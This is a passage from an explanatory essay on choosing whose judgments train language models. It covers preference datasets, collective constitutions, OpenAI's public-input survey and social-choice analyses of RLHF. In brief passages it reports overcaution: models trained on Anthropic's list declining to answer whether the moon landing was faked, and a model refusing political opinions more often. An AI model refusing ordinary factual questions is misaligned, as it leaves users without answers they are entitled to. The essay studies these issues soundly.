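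The researchers ranked the models using data from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each kind of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the top ten models were nearly tied when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, and Asia and Africa were among the smaller groups in the sample.

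Models' rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. The open model Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's models ranked much lower than they did on Chatbot Arena at the time. PRISM's more varied raters don't fully explain that difference, because PRISM also steered people towards controversy and told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. Participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which a model is more likely to produce when someone asks about abortion than about a programming error.

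In its most direct test of who should be asked, PRISM simulated panels drawn from the American or British sample. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers then looked at how everyone else had rated that model. Small panels more often picked a model that the wider population liked less. In the American sample, panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 White people made slightly better choices than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but those choices left non-White participants worse off.

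No panel could have picked a single model that everyone liked best. The model that Americans chose most often was their favourite in only 45 percent of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance in a round of four. This limits what better sampling can achieve if everyone must use the same model, though people who chose another model may have found this one nearly as good.

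### Answers that no rater was offered

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. To find out how many want each, a developer might recruit a representative group and ask each person to choose the best of four replies. If all four replies are secular, the religious raters must pick one of them, and a reward model trained on their choices can't learn that they wanted a religious reply, however many of them the developer recruits.

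To measure how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues first needed to know what people want, so the survey company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the same five countries. These 15,000 people were separate from the 3,603 raters who produced the dataset. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, in a language of their country. For each prompt, they chose among four replies. The researchers had selected two to express opposite values and a third to balance them. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

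Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that political scientists have found in surveys around the world. One is between secular and traditional values. The other is between self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy, and survival, which stresses economic and physical security. The researchers gave a choice 1 point if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's points on each scale. In every country, most people were near the middle of both scales, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

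The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the replies. In English, all 21 models gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive replies. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

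The 41 percent figure probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is. A typical participant answered only about seven questions on each scale. Someone who picked at random among the three selected replies would average 0.5, but about a third of such people would score more than 0.15 above or below that by chance. Careless participants would therefore add to the apparent spread, and many of them would fall outside the models' corner. The main analysis also excludes every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama reply, and satisfaction with current models would show up in those cases.

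The finding about the models' replies doesn't depend on those scores. The researchers had each model answer a prompt four times, as a developer might before asking raters to choose. On average, only 15 percent of these sets contained even one traditional reply, and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one. If every reply had the same chance of being traditional, 15 percent would correspond to a chance of about 4 percent:

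1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

Out of a thousand such sets, about 850 would give a rater no way to express a preference for traditional values. Developers usually try to vary the responses by raising the "temperature", which makes the model's choice of words more random. Changing the temperature did not reliably broaden the range of values expressed, since a model can word the same secular advice in many ways.

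As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four replies together, instructed to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30 to 53 percent. The instruction did not name these values, so the models evidently could produce such replies but rarely did by default.

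The researchers tested whether the wider choice helps in training by preparing three sets of replies to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first came from a single Llama model answering independently, the second was PRISM's original mix from 21 models, and the third came from Llama when asked to write varied replies together. An AI judge based on GPT-4o marked which replies best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models towards those choices. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat untrained ones at expressing the value little more than half the time, so training had hardly changed them. Models trained on the varied replies won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

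This experiment shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn. It didn't test whether people with traditional values would like the resulting model, because the same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the outcome, without using any human choices. The method also relies on a language model to determine what counts as diverse. Forty percent of its sets of replies still had no traditional reply, and religious people might not recognize their faith in the traditional replies it did write.

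Meta used this kind of sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset. For each opening prompt, raters chose among four replies, one ordinary and three deliberately varied. They explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that PRISM could not record directly because it had only one rater per prompt.

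### From a thousand people's votes to a list of principles

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote rules instead of choosing between replies, so they could ask for things no model had offered. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to decide which of two answers is better. Anthropic's employees had written the list in use in 2023. The project asked members of the public: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

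Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements. The organizers supplied 21 examples of suitable statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each according to the researchers. Most people therefore did little more than the required minimum, and participants did not discuss the statements with one another.

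The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to put into practice, which left 275. The researchers ruled out a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because this chatbot had no means of doing so. But the proposal also expressed a view about what a chatbot owes to people other than its user, and a vote on it could have been informative.

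To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure designed to prevent a majority from overruling a minority. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. Each statement's score was

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 85 percent support in both groups would score 0.7225 and just miss it. A statement that everyone in group A and 70 percent of group B supported would also fail. If group B were a fifth of the participants, that statement would have 94 percent support overall.

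Such a rule favours principles that hardly anyone opposes. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and neither side's statement was adopted. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between the adopted principles. The public therefore had a say in general aims, such as honesty and respect, but much less in what to do when two aims conflict, where people are most likely to want different things from a chatbot.

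Anthropic's own constitution also influenced the public list. The researchers set the cut-off so that the list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution, because they feared that a very different list might not work with their training method. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

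About half the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and they more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It is hard to say how much the public arrived at the shared ideas independently, because voters could see examples taken from Anthropic. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, since only the first voters were especially likely to see them.

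### How much the trained model changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their list of principles, a comparison that most of the cases so far lack. The two did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They differed most clearly on a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and measures how much a model relies on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. It trained only one model on each list, so it is uncertain how much the scores would vary if the company repeated the training.

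The researchers found other differences by writing prompts meant to reveal them. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's list explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's list declined to answer. These examples illustrate what changed but can't show how often users would notice.

On OpinionQA, the test based on Pew's polls, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, even though it followed the public's own rules. The gap was two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the public had asked for impartiality and the model more often refused to give a political opinion. People may not want a chatbot's political opinions to match their own, so a low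 score does not necessarily mean the model failed to follow their wishes.

Human raters saw little difference between the models. For helpfulness, the public's model scored 6 and the other scored 8, well within the margin of error. For harmlessness, they scored 0 and 22. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 percent of the time. The paper describes this difference as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The paper also labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

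Those raters were Americans hired through Surge AI, not the people who had written and voted on the principles. Neither test measured whether the model followed the principles as the public that wrote them had intended, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this. The training prompts may also have kept the change small. Both models were trained on the same set, which contained few prompts to which some of the public's principles applied. Anthropic later said that using the same set for both was probably a mistake.

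### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, is a public document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree.

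OpenAI avoided near-identical answers by writing three of the four replies to represent different opinions and taking the fourth from GPT-4o. But it still chose the prompts, so a participant who cared most about privacy or cost could say so only if a prompt raised it. Ziems and colleagues point out that the people who commission ratings, rather than the raters, often decide which values take priority.

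The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same replies according to the document, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the document gave it little guidance. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that participants support the Spec.

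Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to pick up on hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated system missed. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept, and the company said it would be less likely to change the rules with the most authority over its models.

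One change that OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The October edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for a broad audience and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party. The April edition already gave a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of acceptable behaviour. The new sentence made the rule clearer, but a model that followed the old example would have behaved in much the same way.

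OpenAI did not adopt two changes that would have altered its models' behaviour more than those it adopted. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. OpenAI cited the danger of mass political targeting, and said it needed more research and product work before it could allow erotica responsibly. It had been considering a "grown-up mode" since before the survey, so it did not make the change even though participants supported a direction it already favoured.

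The refusal on political targeting is easier to defend. Participants judged each reply from the point of view of someone using the chatbot. The October Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The user might well rate a cleverly tailored letter highly, but the letter also affects the neighbour and other voters. OpenAI says its survey revealed preferences about individual prompts without asking people to weigh such wider effects. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote on the policy, but the limitation comes from OpenAI's survey design. A different design could have described the risk and asked participants what they thought of it.

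OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so they could not say whether the company had understood them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment as a way to keep people in control of how AI behaves. The next survey could ask participants to approve or reject the proposed wording at little extra cost, whether or not they have a right to the final decision.

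## Whose judgment a model should be trained on

OpenAI asked about a thousand people how its models should behave, then decided which of their wishes to follow. Whether it was entitled to do so depends on who should have the final say. The candidates include users, the people affected, the general public, experts, and the developer, applying principles it publishes.

### The case for and against each candidate

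Users know what they asked for and live with the answer, so training on their judgments respects their right to run their own lives. But *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons not to rely on the preferences people reveal through their choices. People sometimes want things that harm them, for instance through addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, people who have always had little may not ask for more. A tenant whose landlord has never repaired anything might be delighted with a timid letter, even though the law entitles her to much more. Better information would not solve all of these problems, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

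People affected by a system can often see harms that others miss. Coyne argues that sometimes only those in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will hurt them. This argument draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position influences what they can know. Affected people also bear consequences they did not choose. But being affected can't entitle someone to a say over every answer. An accurate summary of a bribery trial hurts the minister who took the bribes, but he should have no influence over whether a chatbot provides it.

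A vote by the general public can make a decision legitimate. Gabriel distinguishes principles that someone can justify from principles that people have actively endorsed, and thinks AI that makes decisions on a national or international scale may need the second kind. Majority voting also treats people as equals, but most voters have little at stake in many of these decisions. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when the losers of one vote could win others, but a small religious community could lose every vote about jokes at its expense. It is also unclear which public should vote, since ideas of justice vary between countries and the same chatbot may operate in all of them.

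Experts are the obvious choice for judging questions of fact, but not for judging what a result is worth to the people it affects. There is also no agreed way to identify a moral expert, which Gabriel treats as an obstacle to having AI learn from virtuous people.

Coyne gives two arguments for leaving the decision to the developer. A company has an interest in how its product talks to people, as it does in its other public statements, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible if the company decides alone. Publishing the principles makes it easier to hold the company responsible, because outsiders can compare them with what the model does. The objection is that a few unelected people then decide for everyone else, and publishing the principles does not make them fair or precise. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found growing agreement on words such as "fairness" and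 "responsibility" but deep disagreement about what they require. Private industry produced the largest share of the documents.

A developer can also claim the public's authority without giving up control, which Coyne calls misattribution. If it screens raters for agreement with its own staff and then presents their ratings as an independent view, it appears to share a responsibility that it still holds alone.

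### Matching the judge to the question

The right judge depends on the question, as it did at Penda's clinics in Kenya. Whether a dose of medicine is safe for a child is a question of fact, so the developer should ask people with the relevant knowledge, such as pharmacists and paediatricians.

Whether a joke demeans a group depends heavily on how people understand it. To judge offensiveness, Coyne would look for evidence of the community's standards, normally from a representative sample. OpenAI went further in its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, writing that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, "the preferences of that group should be weighted more heavily".

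OpenAI did not say how much more heavily, and the amount matters a great deal. Suppose the group makes up 5 percent of raters, and 80 percent of its members find a joke demeaning, as do 30 percent of everyone else. With equal votes, 32.5 percent of raters object. Tripling the group's votes would raise that to only 37 percent, and each member's vote would have to count almost 13 times for the objections to reach half.

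Coyne would let the developer decide how long a reply should be, perhaps with evidence of what customers like, because there is no correct answer and outsiders have no standing to decide. This is a convincing argument for letting the developer set the default. But users have a better claim than the developer to decide whether a reply is too long, because they have to read it, and a chatbot can easily let each user choose.

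One reply can raise all three questions. An answer about a vaccine may include a dose and a joke about people who refuse the vaccine, and its length is also a choice. Coyne therefore advises developers to collect separate judgments on each aspect, from different people, instead of asking one group which answer is better overall. This costs more, and Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each aspect counts when they conflict.

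### Procedures that people with different values could accept

Gabriel looks for fair ways of choosing principles for AI, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and build it in. Even someone who had found that theory could not convince everyone else, so they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed. He considers three ways of choosing principles fairly.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they consider life sacred, others because such rights have a good record of preventing suffering. The most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, don't settle how a chatbot should behave in most cases. Rights to goods such as health care and education would provide more guidance but have less support.

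Another is the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

The third option is to combine people's actual views, through a formula or through voting and public debate. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, includes proofs that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each seem mild. Every voting rule therefore has some defect, and a developer has to decide which defects to accept.

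### What a choice between two answers leaves out

The usual way of combining raters' choices can get the result backwards even when the raters represent the population perfectly. Suppose version A of a chatbot tells jokes about a religious minority on request and version B declines. Nine people in ten enjoy A slightly more, by 1 point each. The remaining tenth belong to the minority, and each loses 12 points because the jokes make them a target. On average, A is worse than B:

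0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3

Now suppose a representative sample chooses between A and B according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who gains 1 point from A chooses it 73.1 percent of the time, while someone who loses 12 points almost never does:

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.658

A wins about 66 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.65 points above B when it should score it 0.3 points below. If each member of the minority lost 6 points instead of 12, A would be better on average by 0.3 points, but it would still win about 66 percent of comparisons. People in the minority choose B almost every time in both cases, so the developer can't tell from their choices how much they would lose. If the developer kept only the majority verdict of five raters on each comparison, A's share of wins would rise to 78 percent.

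Developers can ask raters how much better one answer is than another, as Meta did for Llama 2, whose raters could mark an answer as "significantly" or "slightly" better. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried a cheaper substitute. They had a Llama 3 model judge each pair of answers ten times, then trained a reward model to score the two answers further apart when the ten verdicts agreed. They compared the reward model's predictions with human estimates of how many people would prefer each answer. On 106 test questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

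That gain is modest, and it was measured against only three people's estimates. The method also counts how many simulated judges agree without measuring how strongly anyone feels, so it would still favour A in the example. Asking people directly how strongly they feel is better, but one rater may say "significantly" where another would say "slightly" for the same strength of preference, and raters can exaggerate if they know that strong answers count for more.

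The Bradley–Terry formula has a similar weakness because it estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. Someone who always picks the shorter reply appears to have more at stake than someone who wavers between two pieces of advice about cancer. The figures 1 and 12 in the example require a common scale for different people's gains and losses, which is hard to establish in practice.

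### How far ordinary training falls short of the best average

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data, a reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against the other answers that raters see. This rule tends to favour compromises.

In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), a third of users value a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary wins 50.3 percent of comparisons with either alternative, so it ranks first, even though its average value is 1 point and each of the others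 averages 1.33.

The ranking also depends on which answers raters see. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups on 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking of the options on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

They argue that a single model that has to serve everyone should maximize the average reward across types of user. They also prove that no number of anonymous choices can reveal that average, so the developer needs some information about the raters, if only which choices came from the same person. In the joke example, if every rater made the comparison twice, 48 percent would choose A both times, compared with 43 percent if everyone had the same mild preference for A. The difference would show that raters' preferences differ, but it couldn't distinguish a loss of 12 points from a loss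 of 6.

Shirali and colleagues also describe an exact method for a developer that can ask every type of user about every pair, which uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Imagine panels of ten that mirror the population, with nine people who gain 1 point from A and one who loses 12. When such a panel is unanimous, the odds that it chose A are

exp(9 × 1 − 12) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.05

B therefore wins about 95 percent of the unanimous verdicts, which is the right result. But a panel would be unanimous only about once in 130,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method that trains the model directly on choices can reliably find the best average only if it discards the disagreements.

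They tested the idea with three invented types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model matched the users' true average preference on 89.6 percent of test cases, and one trained only on unanimous choices matched it on 93.9 percent. A developer can avoid discarding the other choices by training a reward model for each type of user and averaging their scores, but must then train and store several models.

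Other researchers have asked how bad the loss can get. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define an alignment method's distortion as the worst case of this ratio:

best achievable average benefit / average benefit from the trained model

In this analysis, each person's benefit ranges from 0 to 1, and β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. When β is 12, as in the joke example, no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee more than about a sixth of the highest possible average benefit. Nash learning, which trains a model so that no other model's answers would be preferred to its own in most comparisons, comes close to the best possible guarantee when β is large. Ordinary RLHF has a worst case at least twice as bad, and when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion can grow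 exponentially with β.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the joke example, if B is worth nothing to the majority and A is worth nothing to the minority, A still provides 75 percent of B's average benefit. Nash learning would also choose A, because A wins most comparisons.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a more favourable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which Oko, Ulichney and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the model gave before RLHF. RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee if the two sets of answers come from the same distribution, raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer caps extreme reward scores. The loss grows roughly with the logarithm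 of the mismatch's size. If raters saw some kind of answer 20 times as often as the model produced it, this logarithmic factor would be about 3.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says in its lay summary that, without a mismatch, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. The abstract is less optimistic because it compares RLHF with the best available guarantee, which still allows a large loss when β is large.

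The condition is also hard to combine with a remedy from the public-input projects. Zhang and colleagues deliberately showed raters answers that the model rarely gives, so that people with traditional values had something to choose. The answers raters compared therefore differed from those the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues found no limit to how badly RLHF can do in the worst case when the developer picks the answers in a pair together instead of independently. The theory doesn't show that Meta's dataset has this problem, but a developer that varies its answers has more reason to check the result with each group of users.

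### Averages, worst-off groups and separate models

A developer that knew exactly how much everyone would gain or lose would still have to decide whether to aim for the best average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends averaging with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives it from widely accepted assumptions about rational choice. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, with a one in ten chance of belonging to the minority, might reason the same way and reject A because it lowers the average by 0.3 points. Rawls thought people in that position would first consider the worst outcome they could face.

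The table shows which version of the chatbot each rule would select, depending on how much each member of the minority loses from A. It covers the case where everyone is equally well off under B.

| Rule | Loss of 12 | Loss of 6 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | A | A | A |
| Highest average | B | A | A |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | B | B |
| Highest average, but nobody may lose more than 5 | B | B | A |

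Averaging effects across people lets many small gains outweigh a serious loss for a few. If a developer instead protects the worst-off group, a tiny loss to one group can block a benefit to everyone else. The result also depends on how the developer groups people, because dividing them finely enough will always reveal a group that loses. Limiting how much any individual can lose is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to choose the limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats harm limits and averaging as different ways of choosing from the same set of possible effects on people.

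Raters' choices also can't identify the worst-off group. Adding ten points to every score for one group leaves all its choices unchanged, but may turn the worst-off group into the best-off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for this reason, only averages, weighted or unweighted, give the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the choices. This is not a moral argument against helping the worst-off, and Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer could identify the worst-off group from interviews or evidence of past harm instead.

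Separate models avoid the compromise when an answer affects only its reader. If each type of user in the summary example got its favourite length, the average value would be 3 points, more than twice what any single length could give. Training a model for each group is expensive, but Halpern and colleagues describe cheaper methods that add a small component for each user to a shared model. They also warn that personalization can narrow the information people get and reinforce their existing beliefs.

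Separate models would not help much with the jokes. The majority would get A and the minority B, but the minority would still be the target of jokes that other people generated and shared. The developer would also have to know or guess each user's religion, which many people would rather not reveal.

Newer work looks for guarantees for approaches between averaging everyone's preferences and training a separate model for each person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. It examines whether a chatbot that adapts to users' settings and saved memories could extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups without much more data or computation.

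### False and cruel opinions

A common objection to training on everyone's judgments is that some of those judgments are false or cruel. A representative sample will include people who think vaccines cause autism and people who enjoy seeing a minority humiliated.

Developers can avoid much of the problem of false opinions by choosing a suitable judge for each question. They can ask the public how a chatbot should talk to a parent worried about a vaccine, and rely on medical evidence for what it says about the vaccine's safety. Questions of fact are harder to separate out in politics. Coyne uses the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact of the matter but recommends letting a representative panel decide, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. That gives the panel too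 much power. It could reasonably decide whether a chatbot should volunteer political facts, but a user who asks who won should get the true answer even if most of the panel would prefer silence.

Cruel opinions need a different reply because they can't be disproved. A developer could set limits that no vote can override, based on human rights or on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else. It could also refuse to count pleasure in another person's humiliation as a benefit. If the majority's 1 point didn't count, B would have the higher average however little the minority lost. But someone would then have to distinguish malice from satire, for example a joke about ordinary believers from a joke about a bishop's wealth. Letting the developer decide brings back the worry about a few people deciding for everyone.

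Giving people a say in how a model behaves doesn't require the model to repeat their opinions. A panel member who dislikes a minority has one vote, and other members, including those from the minority, can outvote them. Excluding people for their opinions would make the panel less representative and let whoever decides on exclusions remove honest opponents.

A developer cannot avoid error by choosing better judges either. Gabriel points out that people in the past considered serious injustices acceptable, and that we may be making similar mistakes now. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, so a developer that relied on experts to avoid public prejudice would have trained the same prejudice into its model. Whoever decides, the developer should record the objections and consult people again at regular intervals, including some who disagreed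 last time.
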